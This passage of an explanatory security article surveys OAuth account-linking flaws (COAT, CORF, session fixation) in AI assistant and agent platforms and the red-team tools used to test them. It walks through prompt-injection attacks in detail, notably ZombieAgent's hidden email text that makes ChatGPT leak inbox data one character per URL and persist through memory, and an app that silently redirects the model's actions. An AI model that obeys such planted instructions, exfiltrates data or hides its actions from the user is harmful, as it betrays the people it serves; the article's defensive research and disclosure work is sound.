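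COAT is closely related to the mix-up attack, which two groups of researchers described in 2015 and 2016. In both attacks, a client sends one server's authorization code to another server. Many people thought the mix-up attack was mostly theoretical because it needs a malicious authorization server. "Sign in with Google" uses Google's server, but on an open app platform an attacker can add his own just by registering an app.

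OAuth's standards define a defence in which each authorization server includes its identifier in its response. Luo and colleagues argue that this doesn't suit app platforms, because two apps can share a server. Dropbox's official app and another developer's app for Dropbox, for example, would both return the same identifier, so it wouldn't show which app was involved. The defence would also require thousands of app makers to support a newer standard, and none of the platforms in the study supported the server metadata that the defence normally relies on.

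### COVScan's three questions

Most of the platforms run closed software on their own servers, so the researchers couldn't read the code to see how each one kept track of apps. They built a tool called COVScan to work it out from the outside.

A tester using COVScan picks two ordinary apps on the platform, A and B, and starts to link both, so the test doesn't need a malicious app. The tool intercepts the tester's own browser traffic, keeps an unused code from each app, and works through up to three questions.

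1. Do both apps have the same redirect_uri? If so, the platform must be relying on the state, and it is vulnerable to COAT.
2. If the addresses differ, can the tester link app A after changing the callback address to app B's? If this works, the platform ignored the address and followed the state, so it is vulnerable to COAT.
3. If that fails, does it work with a code from app B as well? If so, the platform followed the address and is vulnerable to CORF. If not, it compares the two and is secure.

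The last question is necessary because a failure at question 2 could mean either that the platform detected the mismatch or that it sent app A's code to app B's server, which rejected it. With a code from app B, the attempt fails only if the platform checks for the mismatch.

COVScan checks whether linking failed by searching the platform's replies for words such as "error" and "invalid", which could give wrong results. It is also less automatic than an ordinary scanner, because a person has to log in and click through each platform's pages. Still, its results matched the researchers' manual attacks on every platform where they could compare the two. Three platforms could not be compared because they had fixed their flaws before the tool existed.

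The team also checked COVScan's results against the source code of four open-source automation platforms: n8n, Activepieces, Automatisch and Nango. The results matched the code, and all four platforms lacked the defence.

### 16 of 18 platforms

Luo and colleagues started with 24 well-known platforms and dropped six that didn't accept apps from outside developers. Eleven of the remaining 18 were vulnerable to COAT and another five to CORF. All eight virtual assistants and all four smart-home platforms had one of the flaws, as did four of the six workflow automation services, which connect apps so that an event in one triggers an action in another.

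Seven of the platforms vulnerable to COAT gave some or all apps the same callback address. Five gave apps their own addresses but ignored them when deciding where to send the code. Power Automate is in both groups because it treated Microsoft's apps and other companies' apps differently.

Account linking in Zapier and IFTTT was secure because both already compared an app ID in the state with one in the redirect_uri. Zapier's ChatGPT plugin had let a web page read a user's email, but secure account linking does not prevent that attack.

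The researchers used only their own accounts and never tried to publish a malicious app. On platforms that reviewed apps before other people could use them, they used a single account for both attacker and victim. The results therefore show that the linking process was vulnerable, but not how easily a malicious app would have passed review.

On nine platforms, the attacker only needed the victim to click a link, and didn't have to get an app through review or persuade anyone to choose it. These platforms started the linking process whenever a logged-in user's browser opened a particular address, without checking that the user meant to start it. They also let users link unpublished apps, and sent the browser straight to the app's server without asking the user to press another button. For COAT, the honest app's server also had to skip its consent page.

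Power Automate, Microsoft's workflow automation service, was the most serious case. With one click, an attacker could take over a victim's access to more than 50 Microsoft services, including Outlook email and Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and other secrets. Microsoft's own apps showed no consent prompt because Power Automate trusted them automatically. The victim didn't need a Power Automate account, only a browser logged in to Microsoft.

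According to the Black Hat slides *One Hack to Rule Them All* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024), Power Automate detected that the browser finishing the process didn't belong to the user who had started it, but by then it had already sent the code to the attacker's server.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10. The company replaced the shared callback address and, in the words of a talk quoted in the paper, "ripped apart, rearchitected the whole connectors ecosystem".

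By November 2024, the researchers had informed the owners of all 16 vulnerable platforms, and 11 had replied. Nine of the platforms had a fix, but for three of them it was only an extra consent page.

### The unnamed "leading LLM platform"

One of the five platforms vulnerable to CORF was an AI assistant with plugins, which Luo and colleagues describe as "a leading LLM platform" with 180 million weekly users. The platform gave each plugin its own redirect_uri and issued no state value.

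An attacker could connect someone to the attacker's own account at a plugin just by sending them a link. After the researchers reported this, the platform's engineers began generating and requiring a state value.

The platform was still vulnerable to CORF. It could use the new state to confirm that Dana had started to link a plugin, but it didn't check which plugin. An attacker now needed her to start linking his plugin, which is harder than getting her to click a link. The paper doesn't list this platform among the nine open to one-click attacks. The engineers fixed CORF after the researchers contacted them again.

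OAuth's published security advice covered the missing state value, but according to the researchers, no IETF specification covered CORF. An engineer who followed the advice carefully could have thought the first fix was enough and missed CORF.

The paper doesn't identify the platform, but it's reasonable to infer that it was ChatGPT. The introduction names ChatGPT plugins as an example of the systems studied. The platform was also large, and its apps were plugins that each had their own callback address, as ChatGPT's did.

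This platform issued no state parameter, which fits ChatGPT less well. In a note on the installation flaw that Salt Labs found, Carmel wrote that ChatGPT did have one, but with a guessable value. The two teams may have tested ChatGPT at different times, one of them may have described it loosely, or the platform may have been another company's. The paper doesn't mention Salt Labs, so any link between the two findings is also an inference.

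The other AI platform in the study was ByteDance's Coze, which people use to build AI assistants. It was vulnerable too, and an attack needed only one click.

### Linking the victim's account to the attacker

COAT and CORF need a malicious app, but the 2024 slides also describe an attack that needs only an ordinary user account on the platform. The attacker starts to link Codebarn to his own Hub account, copies the URL that Hub gives him, and sends it to Dana. If she opens it, Hub links her Codebarn account to his Hub account as long as she approves or Codebarn skips the consent page.

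This flaw gives the attacker access to the victim's data. It is the reverse of the one Salt Labs found in ChatGPT, which added the attacker's plugin to the victim's account.

Phone apps are a common cause. Dana is logged in to Hub's app, but to link Codebarn, the app has to open her phone's browser, where she may not be logged in to Hub. The app can't pass its login to the browser, so Hub puts an identifier for her linking session in the address that the app opens. Anyone who opens that address then completes the linking on her behalf. Websites that handle logins and account linking on different domains can have the same problem.

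The state value doesn't prevent this, even if it is random and Hub checks it. The attacker's link carries his linking session to Dana's browser, so the state matches the session. Hub doesn't check whether she is the user who started that session. PKCE doesn't help either, because her browser completes the whole exchange with Codebarn in a single attempt.

The team found this flaw on 16 of 25 platforms, including some that didn't accept outside apps. In total, 24 of the 25 were vulnerable to this attack, COAT or CORF. Zapier and IFTTT were not vulnerable to COAT or CORF, so at least one of them had this flaw if the slides and the later paper cover the same open platforms, as their matching figures suggest.

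In a later paper, *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the attack cross-user OAuth session fixation. They found it at 40 vendors, including makers of ordinary apps, automation platforms and services for AI agents.

The table compares it with the attacks that have similar names or effects.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result |
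| --- | --- | --- |
| COAT | A malicious app on the platform | The attacker can use the victim's account at another app |
| CORF | A malicious app on the platform | The victim unknowingly uses the attacker's account at another app |
| Cross-user OAuth session fixation | An ordinary account and a link | The attacker can use the victim's account at an app |
| Cross-plugin request forgery | Text that the model reads | The model misuses the victim's own linked account |

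The researchers wrote a program called OASIS to search Android apps for session fixation by reading their code without running it. OASIS first looks for apps that seem to link accounts, such as those with a screen that displays the names and logos of well-known services together. It then excludes apps that exchange codes on the phone itself or open another installed app.

OASIS then checks whether the app reads the code and state when the browser finishes. An app that reads them can confirm that its own logged-in user started the process. If the app doesn't, the platform's server probably has only the session identifier from the link, and OASIS reports the app as vulnerable.

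The researchers tested OASIS on 27 apps they had confirmed could link accounts. It correctly reported 20 of the 23 vulnerable apps and raised no false alarms about the other four. This is a good result on a small sample, but the test didn't measure what share of all Android apps has the flaw.

### One token store for many agents

An AI agent's developer may want the agent to use Dropbox, GitHub and many other services, but not want to write the OAuth code for each one. Some companies now offer to handle OAuth for developers. *Back to the Future* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this OAuth-as-a-Service. The provider links the accounts and stores the tokens, and the agent either gets a token from the provider or has the provider call the service.

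Like PluginLab, such a provider concentrates risk, but here the customers can also be a threat to one another.

COAT originally needed a platform with an open app store. When developers share a provider, an attacker can sign up as a developer and add a malicious connector (the provider's link to an outside service) to his own agent. He can then target users of another developer's agent, even if that developer accepts no outside apps. The 2026 paper found flaws that crossed between customers at eight providers.

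Luo and colleagues reported two such problems in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for building and running AI agents. It was vulnerable to session fixation, so an attacker could start linking Dropbox through an agent, send the resulting link to a victim, and gain access to the victim's files. No consent page appeared if the victim had approved the connection before.

The other problem was COAT between customers. AgentCore used the same redirect_uri for every customer and every connector, so an attacker could create a connector whose server redirected the victim to Dropbox, and AgentCore would send the victim's Dropbox authorization code to the attacker.

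Amazon has fixed both flaws. To stop session fixation, AgentCore now sends the browser back to the application where the user is logged in, so the application can confirm that the same person started and finished the process. To stop COAT, Amazon gave every connector its own redirect_uri, ending in a unique random identifier, and made AgentCore check that the address matches.

The session fixation defence can create a new vulnerability if an attacker can choose the address for that last redirect, because the browser may then send the victim's code to the attacker. The 2025 slides describe this flaw in Microsoft's Power Apps and Azure Logic Apps. Microsoft has fixed both.

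Microsoft also fixed a flaw in Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents. In the researchers' demonstration, the victim's company had restricted an agent to its own staff. The attacker built another agent with a malicious login server and sent the victim a link to it. One click on the link sent the attacker the victim's code for the company's agent, which let him log in to that agent as the victim and access whatever data and tools the company had connected to it.

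An attacker doesn't need COAT against some providers, because they register only once with a service such as GitHub and use the same client ID for every customer's agent. GitHub can't distinguish between these agents, so if Dana approves one, it may approve another without asking her. The slides recommend a separate client ID for each agent.

### The draft standard

Luo and Fung, two of the researchers, are working with Würtele and Hosseyni of the University of Stuttgart to change OAuth's official security guidance. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) is a draft that extends the guidance Lodderstedt and colleagues published in January 2025. It gives COAT and CORF the more general names "cross-toolkit OAuth account takeover" and "cross-toolkit OAuth request forgery", where a toolkit is a set of tools that an agent or platform can use.

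The draft requires a client to give each connection its own redirect_uri, store a matching identifier in the user's session, and stop if the two disagree, as Zapier and IFTTT already did. A provider with many customers must also distinguish between them. The latest version adds a warning that separate redirect_uris don't prevent COAT if the client never compares them with the stored identifiers. Five of the platforms in the 2025 paper made this mistake.

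Clients can rely on the older defence, in which each server identifies itself by name, only under strict conditions. For instance, the client has to use that name to look up the server's addresses. The name gives no protection if developers typed the addresses in by hand, as they did on all the platforms in the 2025 paper.

To prevent session fixation, the draft requires the client to confirm that the same user starts and finishes linking an account. It leaves the method open because a phone app and a website may need different ones. To address the shared client ID problem, it requires a provider either to register each customer separately with the outside service or to show its own consent page that identifies the customer.

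These rules are not yet official. The IETF's OAuth working group adopted the draft in December 2025, and Würtele and colleagues released the current version in July 2026. The group had not sent it to the IETF's leadership for approval by then, and it still contained notes about unfinished parts. As is routine for IETF drafts, the current version expires on 7 January 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

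## GPT actions and connectors after plugins

Some news reports treat custom GPTs as plugins under a new name, but most GPTs call no outside service at all. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service*, checked the 500 most popular GPTs and found that 409 used none. Another 79 used one service, and 12 used two or more. (The paper also gives the number of GPTs with outside services as 109, which seems to be its count of web domains.)

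GPT actions are the successor to plugins. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) describes how the model still picks the endpoint and writes the data for the call.

Many plugin makers moved their services to GPTs. Yan and colleagues searched a directory of GPTs for the name of each of the 1,038 plugins in their study and compared the icons. They found matches for 417 plugins, about 40%. The rest had disappeared or had changed too much for this method to find.

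### Signing in to an action

OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* lists three authentication options: none, an API key or OAuth. An API key identifies the GPT to the service, so there is no user account to link. Builders need OAuth when the action works with each user's own account. They enter a client ID, a client secret and the authorization server's addresses in the GPT editor. The editor then gives them a callback address.

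Plugin makers had to publish their settings in a manifest at a fixed path on the API's domain, where anyone might find it. The manifest also showed that the plugin's author had some control over that domain. Actions don't need a manifest, so a GPT builder can paste in a description of someone else's API, although for OAuth they still need a client ID and secret that the service accepts.

The callback address has the form `/aip/g-some_gpt_id/oauth/callback` on ChatGPT's domain, with a different ID for each GPT. Some plugin servers checked only the domain of the callback address, and an action's server can have the same flaw.

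Developers' logs show ChatGPT using the state value that OpenAI requires for actions. In *Custom GPT Action*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer with a broken login posted a callback address that contained a code and a state. Another developer describes the same two values in *GPT Actions Error*.

The forum also suggests when OpenAI fixed the flaw that let an attacker install a plugin on someone else's account. Salt Labs sent OpenAI the details on 10 July 2023. Eleven days later, kevinpiac (2023), in *Updating ChatGPT Plugin to Use 'State'*, was replying to a question about adding the state value to a plugin. The timing fits a fix that month but doesn't prove one. A callback address also can't show whether ChatGPT compares the state with the user's session and with the GPT they were linking. ChatGPT needs to make both comparisons, because a state that is valid for every app allows CORF.

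According to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, every address in an action's OAuth flow must be on the same domain as the API, unless it belongs to Google, Microsoft or Adobe. Without this rule, a builder could have Dana sign in at Codebarn and have ChatGPT send her Codebarn token in calls to the builder's own server. The exceptions still allow this with Google, Microsoft and Adobe accounts, which often hold people's email or files, so users signing in with those accounts have to judge the builder from the consent page.

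The rule covers only the addresses the builder enters, so it would not by itself stop a malicious authorization server from redirecting Dana's browser to a different service, as in COAT.

The makers of actions still run the authorization servers, and some have been unsure how the OAuth flow works. In *How to validate OpenAI calling /token for actions*, a developer expected ChatGPT to send the state again when it requested a token, and worried that otherwise anyone could request one. Someone correctly replied that ChatGPT identifies itself with the client ID and secret, but these show only that the request comes from ChatGPT. The server must use the authorization code to determine which user's token to return, which the reply didn't mention. A server that gets this wrong can give one user access to another's account, and OpenAI can't detect the mistake from its side.

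No one appears to have published an OAuth flaw specific to GPT actions. This could be because OpenAI and the builders have made fewer mistakes, or because few people have looked for such flaws. Yan, Yu and colleagues, for instance, collected the domains that GPTs contact but left security testing for later work.

### Confirming a call

With actions, ChatGPT itself asks the user for confirmation instead of leaving that to the developer. The builder can mark each endpoint as "consequential" or not. OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room.

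ChatGPT must ask the user for confirmation every time it calls an endpoint that the builder has marked as consequential. For endpoints marked as not consequential, it shows an "always allow" button that lets the user skip future confirmations. If the builder sets nothing, ChatGPT treats GET requests as not consequential and all others as consequential.

This is an improvement on 2023, when the text on Rehberger's web page could stop the model from asking for confirmation. Injected text can't press a button in ChatGPT's interface. Under the default settings, making a private GitHub repository public would require confirmation each time, so Dana would have had a chance to stop the attack on Chat with Code.

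The defaults may not prevent the email theft. If the email search is a GET request, Dana can by default allow it permanently, and a hostile page can then trigger it without another prompt. The defaults rest on the same assumption as OpenAI's early rule for plugins, that reading data is safer than changing it. They also depend on the builder's honesty and competence, because a builder can mark a dangerous endpoint as not consequential, and a badly designed API might change data in response to a GET request.

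Actions make some dangerous combinations less likely. An action belongs to a single GPT, whereas plugins from different makers could share a conversation. A GPT can use either actions or connected apps, but not both. A builder could still put a web reader and an email service in the same GPT, which would combine the two kinds of tool used in the 2023 attack. WebPilot, which fetched the hostile page in that attack, was among the services popular GPTs used most in 2025.

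In its production notes, OpenAI also discourages some habits of plugin makers. It says descriptions should not encourage the model to use an action when the user hasn't asked for that kind of service, as Expedia's plugin description did, and that an action should normally return raw data instead of sentences. This is sensible advice, but raw data can still contain hostile text, for example in a to-do item that someone else wrote.

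| | Plugins in 2023 | GPT actions | Effect on the 2023 flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-in settings | In a manifest on the maker's domain | In the GPT editor | Removes the manifest that outsiders could download |
| Callback address | One per plugin | One per GPT | The maker's server must still compare the whole address |
| State value | Guessable when Salt Labs tested it | Required | Blocks forged installation links if ChatGPT checks it against the session |
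| Issuing codes | The maker's server | The maker's server | A mistake like PluginLab's is still possible |
| Confirmation | The maker had to build it | ChatGPT asks, subject to the builder's setting | Can stop forged calls, but not those the user has permanently allowed |

### Plugin servers that stayed open

The most detailed evidence about the services behind actions comes from the plugins that became GPTs. To find a plugin's manifest, Yan and colleagues replaced the path in the URL of its legal document with the standard manifest path. They sent their test requests from three IP addresses at different times, in case a server was blocking them or was temporarily unavailable.

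Two companies accounted for 28 of the 173 plugins that returned data, MixerBox with 18 and the owner of copilot.us with 10. Both specialised in products built around GPT, so specialists as well as inexperienced hobbyists were leaving servers open.

The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI, which acknowledged the findings but said fixing them was outside its scope. When the researchers repeated the requests on 9 April 2024, the number had fallen to 111. Some makers may have secured their servers, but others may have shut them down because plugins were ending that day. The researchers had not contacted the makers and didn't know whether OpenAI had.

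Some old plugin servers stayed open after the plugins moved to the GPT Store. The researchers gave the same prompts to 70 GPTs and the matching plugin APIs and got essentially identical results, which indicates that the GPTs were using the same APIs. Of the 417 plugins that continued as GPTs, 41 still returned data to outsiders.

An open API poses different risks from a stolen account. A stranger could build a product on the API without paying its maker, or overload the server with requests. Yan and colleagues do not report obtaining any user's private data.

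### ZombieAgent

Linking Gmail through a connector is now enough to create the combination that Rehberger exploited with two plugins, because ChatGPT can open web pages itself. Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, reported to OpenAI a group of attacks on connectors in September 2025. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, explains how an email could make ChatGPT leak data from the inbox that received it.

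An earlier Radware attack, ShadowLeak, used hidden text in an email to make ChatGPT's deep research feature add private data to a web address and open it. OpenAI later restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it found them, even when told to add something. ZombieAgent gets around this by supplying every address in advance.

Suppose Dana has connected her Gmail account. The attack goes as follows, with some details invented.

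1. The attacker sends Dana an email that looks ordinary. It also contains instructions in white text on a white background, with a long list of web addresses.
2. Dana asks ChatGPT to summarise her new email. ChatGPT reads the inbox, including the hidden text.
3. ChatGPT follows the instructions. It finds a sensitive piece of text, such as the day her landlord will visit, and converts it to lower case, giving `tuesday`.
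4. ChatGPT opens `collector.example/t0`, then `collector.example/u1`, `collector.example/e2` and so on, with one address for each character.
5. The attacker's server records which addresses ChatGPT opened, and he reads the word from the log.

The number in each address gives the character's position, so the attacker can put the characters in order. For blocks of ten characters, the email needs 260 addresses for letters and 100 for digits, plus some for spaces. Each listed address is complete, and ChatGPT is allowed to open it. The attacker reads the data from which addresses ChatGPT opens, so a rule against altering them does not stop the leak.

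Radware calls this a zero-click attack because Dana doesn't have to open the email or click a link, although she does have to ask ChatGPT for something that involves Gmail. ChatGPT opens the addresses from OpenAI's servers before Dana sees a reply. The requests don't pass through her computer, so security software there can't block them. A weaker version loads images in the user's browser instead.

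In another version, Dana gives ChatGPT a file from the attacker that contains the instructions, so no email is needed. Radware also warns that anything ChatGPT reads through a connector could contain them, including a shared document or a comment on a work ticket.

Radware used a file to make the attack permanent through ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about the user between conversations. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by stopping ChatGPT from using its memory after using a connector in the same chat, and from opening an attacker's addresses from memory. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. The file therefore made ChatGPT remember to look for an email with a certain subject whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The addresses were in the email, so ChatGPT never had to open one from memory. A second stored rule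 made it remember any sensitive information the user shared.

Radware also showed how the attack could spread. The hidden text made ChatGPT send email addresses from the inbox to the attacker's server, which automatically mailed the same instructions to each one. Because the server sent these emails, ChatGPT didn't need permission to send email.

Bugcrowd, the company that receives bug reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within four days of the first report. Radware says an improved version worked every time but doesn't give the number of attempts. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the report.

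Neither the cause of the delay nor the content of the fix is public. OpenAI could have extended its rule about addresses in memory to addresses in email, which would block this way of getting data out. But the model would still follow a stranger's instructions, and ZombieAgent got around an earlier restriction on sending data out.

Like the 2023 email chain, ZombieAgent starts with a stranger's text and ends with web requests that carry the data away. The main difference is that the text now comes from Dana's own inbox, where anyone who knows her address can put it. In 2023 she could have protected herself by avoiding unfamiliar sites. Gmail supplies both the instructions and the data, so isolating connectors from one another would not have stopped the attack.

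### One app misdirecting another

A malicious app can also insert text directly into the conversation. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2026 on ChatGPT's apps, which numbered 888 by then.

An app can post a message to the model, such as a request to summarize its results. The researchers built a sightseeing app that returned a real list of viewpoints near Tokyo, then posted a message claiming that the user really needed to go to Osaka. The message also made the model print only "Enjoy your trip!" so that nothing looked wrong. When the user later asked for hotels, ChatGPT called a separate hotel app to search in Osaka. In another version, the message made ChatGPT call the hotel app immediately, without a request from the user.

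Both versions worked on all six models Wang and colleagues tested, including GPT 5.5 Thinking, though for GPT 5.2 Thinking they had to reword the message as if the user were making a correction. They don't report success rates, and they used their own apps, which never went through OpenAI's review. Iqbal and colleagues had warned in 2023 that one plugin might influence what ChatGPT sent to another. Wang and colleagues showed this happening, and the user would probably blame the hotel app.

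They also found two undocumented settings for these messages. One gives a message the priority of OpenAI's own instructions, and the other hides it from the user. The attack works without these settings, but they make it stronger and harder to notice. OpenAI could remove both without breaking any documented feature. Removing the messages themselves would be more disruptive, because 75 apps used them. Even then, an app could still influence the model through its description.

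The researchers reported the messages and the hidden settings to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI classified the report as out of scope for its bug bounty, which treated prompt injection as a matter of model behaviour. The settings were still available to every app in May.

### What users approve now

By late 2026, permission for a connected app depends mainly on what the user or their employer chooses. OpenAI lists four settings, though not every app has all of them: "always ask", "allow read actions", "allow low-risk actions" and "allow all actions". OpenAI tells administrators that under "allow read actions", ChatGPT reads from the app without asking but asks before making changes. Administrators can set a default for the whole workspace and a different rule for a particular app.

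When ChatGPT asks for approval, it shows a card with the app and the proposed action. According to OpenAI, the user may be able to refuse, allow the action once, allow future low-risk actions or always allow it. A setting can apply to a single linked account, so Dana could set stricter rules for her work email than for her personal one.

These controls work better against the attack on Chat with Code than against ZombieAgent. Making a repository public is a change, and Dana would have reason to refuse it. She asked ChatGPT to read her inbox, so she would probably approve that even if ChatGPT asked every time. The settings cover what ChatGPT does with the app, but the data in ZombieAgent left through ChatGPT's own web access. Protection against a similar attack therefore has to come from OpenAI's restrictions on opening web addresses, or from the model recognising the hidden instructions.

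OpenAI warns that restricting an app's direct actions does not necessarily limit what ChatGPT retrieves from data it has already synced from the app. A company could turn off live searches of its documents and still leave their synced contents available to the model.

OpenAI says that certain plugins now let users review and confirm transactions such as asset trades, which the financial provider then carries out. A user who approves requests out of habit could lose money as well as expose private email.

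OpenAI has also strengthened account linking. Installing one of the new plugins can start linking, but OpenAI states that the user must still complete any authorization the service requires. ChatGPT supports the older defence in which each authorization server includes its identifier in its response. If a newer app's server doesn't support this, OpenAI gives the app a separate callback address. Apps from before that change keep a shared address. An older app whose server doesn't send its identifier would have neither protection, though ChatGPT may make some other check.

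OpenAI can now also compare the verified email address on a linked account with the domains a company owns, and refuse to link a work account outside the company's workspace. This would have helped against the thefts from AskTheCode and Charts by Kesem AI, in which the attacker linked the victim's account to his own ChatGPT account. The company has to ask OpenAI to turn the protection on, and it covers only supported apps and not personal accounts.

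GPT actions are coming to an end. According to a help article quoted in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), personal accounts can no longer create GPTs, and creation ended for affected Enterprise workspaces on 26 October 2026. When a builder moves a GPT to one of the new plugins, OpenAI does not transfer the GPT's actions automatically, so the builder has to set up and test a replacement. For services that began as plugins in 2023, the replacement will be the third version of their connection to ChatGPT.

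## What finding each flaw required

Finding these flaws required more than a chat window, but not access to OpenAI's source code. Depending on the flaw, the researchers needed accounts to attack, a server to receive leaked data, or a way to change a request as it passed between the browser and a website.

The table lists what a tester needed to confirm each flaw. A dagger (†) marks an entry inferred from how the attack works. The other entries come from published accounts of the tests.

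| | Linked third-party account | Second user account | Server or plugin run by the tester | Second plugin in the conversation | Control of browser traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zapier chain | Yes, Gmail through Zapier | No† | Yes, a web page and an address to collect the summary | Yes, WebPilot | No† |
| Chat with Code | Yes, GitHub | No† | Yes, a web page | Yes, WebPilot, though perhaps avoidable | No† |
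| Installation flaw | No† | Yes, to play the victim† | Yes, a plugin and its authorization server | No† | Yes, to copy the callback link before the browser used it† |
| AskTheCode | Yes, GitHub | Yes, to play the victim† | No† | No† | Yes, to replace the member ID |
| Charts by Kesem AI | Yes, at Kesem AI | Yes, to play the victim† | Yes, a server to receive the code | No† | Only to copy and edit a link |
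| CORF | Yes, at two apps | No | Only for a full attack | No† | Yes, to swap the callback address and the code |

Finding the two forgery chains required a second plugin in the conversation but no control of the browser, while finding the four OAuth flaws required control of the browser but no second plugin.

Noticing a flaw could require less than confirming it. A tester who received a code from PluginLab for someone else's member ID would have known that something was wrong, but Salt Labs needed a GitHub account with private code to show what an attacker could read.

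The second user account is easy to overlook because most software tests use only one. *AuraForge* (2026), a paper on training AI coding agents to write secure code, describes a flaw in Sentry that only a test with two accounts would reveal. When someone signs in through their company's identity provider and their email address already belongs to a Sentry account, Sentry asks them to confirm that it should link the two. The vulnerable code checked that the account existed, which was always true, but not that the person confirming the link owned it. A tester with one account would have linked their own login to it and seen no problem. The test that reveals the flaw logs in as an attacker, starts a sign-in that leads to the victim's email address, confirms the link, and then checks the victim's account.

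The work required little equipment. The malicious app that Luo and colleagues published from their attack on Power Automate consists of two short scripts. One redirects the victim's browser to Microsoft's login page, with a setting that suppresses the prompt. The other returns a made-up token and saves whatever Power Automate sends it, including the victim's authorization code, to a text file.

### What endpoint scanners send and grade

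Endpoint scanners such as promptfoo, NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT send test prompts to a single chat or model interface and grade the replies.

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes, which send prompts designed to make the target fail. The target can be a bare model or a whole application with tools. By default, garak collects five responses to each prompt, and its detectors check every response for the intended failure. According to Giskard's *Run Garak and DeepTeam Scanners*, garak mainly replays a fixed set of published attacks.

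The `agent_breaker` probe in garak attacks an agent's tools. The user describes the tools in a file, or the probe prompts the agent to list them. A separate model then looks for weaknesses in each tool and writes attacks. The probe makes up to five attempts per tool by default, each in a new conversation.

In garak, a judge model uses the text of each reply to decide whether the attack on the tool worked. It could record a success if the agent falsely claims to have sent an email, or miss one if the agent sends an email without mentioning it. Garak's command-line options let the user choose a target, probes and detectors, but none sets up a second user or an OAuth flow.

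Microsoft's PyRIT has similar parts: prompts, converters that rewrite them, targets that receive them and scorers that grade the result. A target can be a model or, for testing indirect prompt injection, something like a storage account that holds the attacker's text until an agent reads it.

Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection Attack (XPIA) via a website* demonstrates the attack with a web page that contains an instruction to talk like a space pirate. A simulated agent, whose only tool fetches web pages, is asked what is on the page, and a scorer checks whether the reply contains the words "space pirate". In the October 2025 run shown in the documentation, the model didn't talk like a pirate, but it quoted the whole page, including the instruction, so the scorer recorded a successful attack. PyRIT has more careful scorers, but the example shows the risk of grading an attack by the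 words in the reply.

PyRIT can also test a real product through a real account. The component in Microsoft's *WebSocket Copilot Target* signs in to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, with a username and password, and the one in Microsoft's *Playwright Copilot Target* operates Copilot through an automated browser. Testing this way is much closer to Dana's situation, because the account could have a real mailbox. But the browser is meant for typing prompts into Copilot, and a tester who wanted to swap one user's authorization code for another's would have to build that separately.

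Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 test modules, which promptfoo also calls plugins. One is named Account Takeover, but it tests whether telecom companies' AI systems are vulnerable to frauds such as SIM swaps.

Another module tests for broken object level authorization, where a system hands over a record without checking whether the person asking may see it. PluginLab's server had this flaw. In the example prompt in Promptfoo's *LLM agent red teaming plugins*, a supposed customer service worker urgently needs the order history and payment details of customer 54321. This tests whether someone can talk an agent into fetching another person's data. Salt Labs changed an ID in a web request to PluginLab's server, so a model that refused every such prompt would have made no difference.

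### Looking past the reply

Promptfoo and Microsoft both now offer ways to check an agent's actions as well as its written output. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* explains that without tracing, an attack strategy receives only the agent's final responses. If the developers add tracing, promptfoo also gets an ordered record of the agent's tool calls. The grader can then catch an agent that gave a safe answer after doing something unsafe, or that requested data with another user's ID.

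Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a testing framework for engineers who are still building a system. It is built on PyRIT, which is mainly for researchers who attack finished systems from outside.

A RAMPART test plants hostile text somewhere the agent reads, such as an inbox, and then asks the agent to do something harmless, such as summarise some reports. It can check whether the agent called a particular tool with particular data, for instance an email tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. Afterwards it removes the planted text.

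Microsoft's *XPIA*, the guide to these tests, explains how RAMPART handles agents whose tool calls it can't observe. If RAMPART has access only to the replies, has recorded no tool calls and would otherwise rate the result safe, it changes the verdict to "undetermined", because the agent may have used tools without the test detecting it. That is the right verdict, and a tester outside OpenAI would often have to settle for it, since outsiders can't add tracing to ChatGPT and can see only what its interface displays.

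### What a chat reply can reveal

The installation flaw was in ChatGPT's web server, so chat replies would not have revealed it. A scanner could have prompted ChatGPT to say whether the server checked the state value, but the reply would have been a guess.

Replies also look normal after someone has exploited one of the OAuth flaws. When the attacker asks for the private repositories behind Dana's AskTheCode account, ChatGPT lists them just as it would for Dana. The reply contains the stolen data, but a grader would have to know that the repositories belong to someone else. After a CORF attack, ChatGPT might tell Dana that it has saved her note to Codebarn, which is true, but the note went to the attacker's account.

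An unfamiliar plugin's name in a later conversation could make Dana suspect that something had installed the plugin, but it wouldn't show which check was missing.

Cross-plugin request forgery attacks leave more evidence in the conversation, which is how Willison reconstructed much of the Zapier attack. But the model's replies are unreliable even for these attacks, because the attacker can instruct the model not to mention what it did.

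In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of theft doesn't show in the agent's reply. They put instructions in web pages, including in the titles and descriptions that an agent loads when it previews a link, and asked the agent to summarise each page. In 480 runs, the agent sent private data to the attacker's server about 89% of the time, and checks on the final reply missed 95% of the successful attacks.

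Those rates probably don't apply to ChatGPT, because Lan and colleagues used a small open model and put the secret directly in its context, so the agent never had to fetch anything from an account. But any agent that can contact a server before it answers can leak data and still write a good summary.

Promptfoo has a test that avoids this problem by ignoring the agent's reply. Its *Indirect Web Pwn Strategy* describes how promptfoo generates a realistic web page with hidden instructions, asks the agent to visit it, and logs any request to a tracking address. If a request arrives, the agent has failed. Promptfoo's *Data exfil* adds that the log captures the data attached to the address. The setup closely resembles the page and collecting address in Rehberger's attack. When promptfoo runs the same web pages with its other test modules, a language model grades the reply instead.

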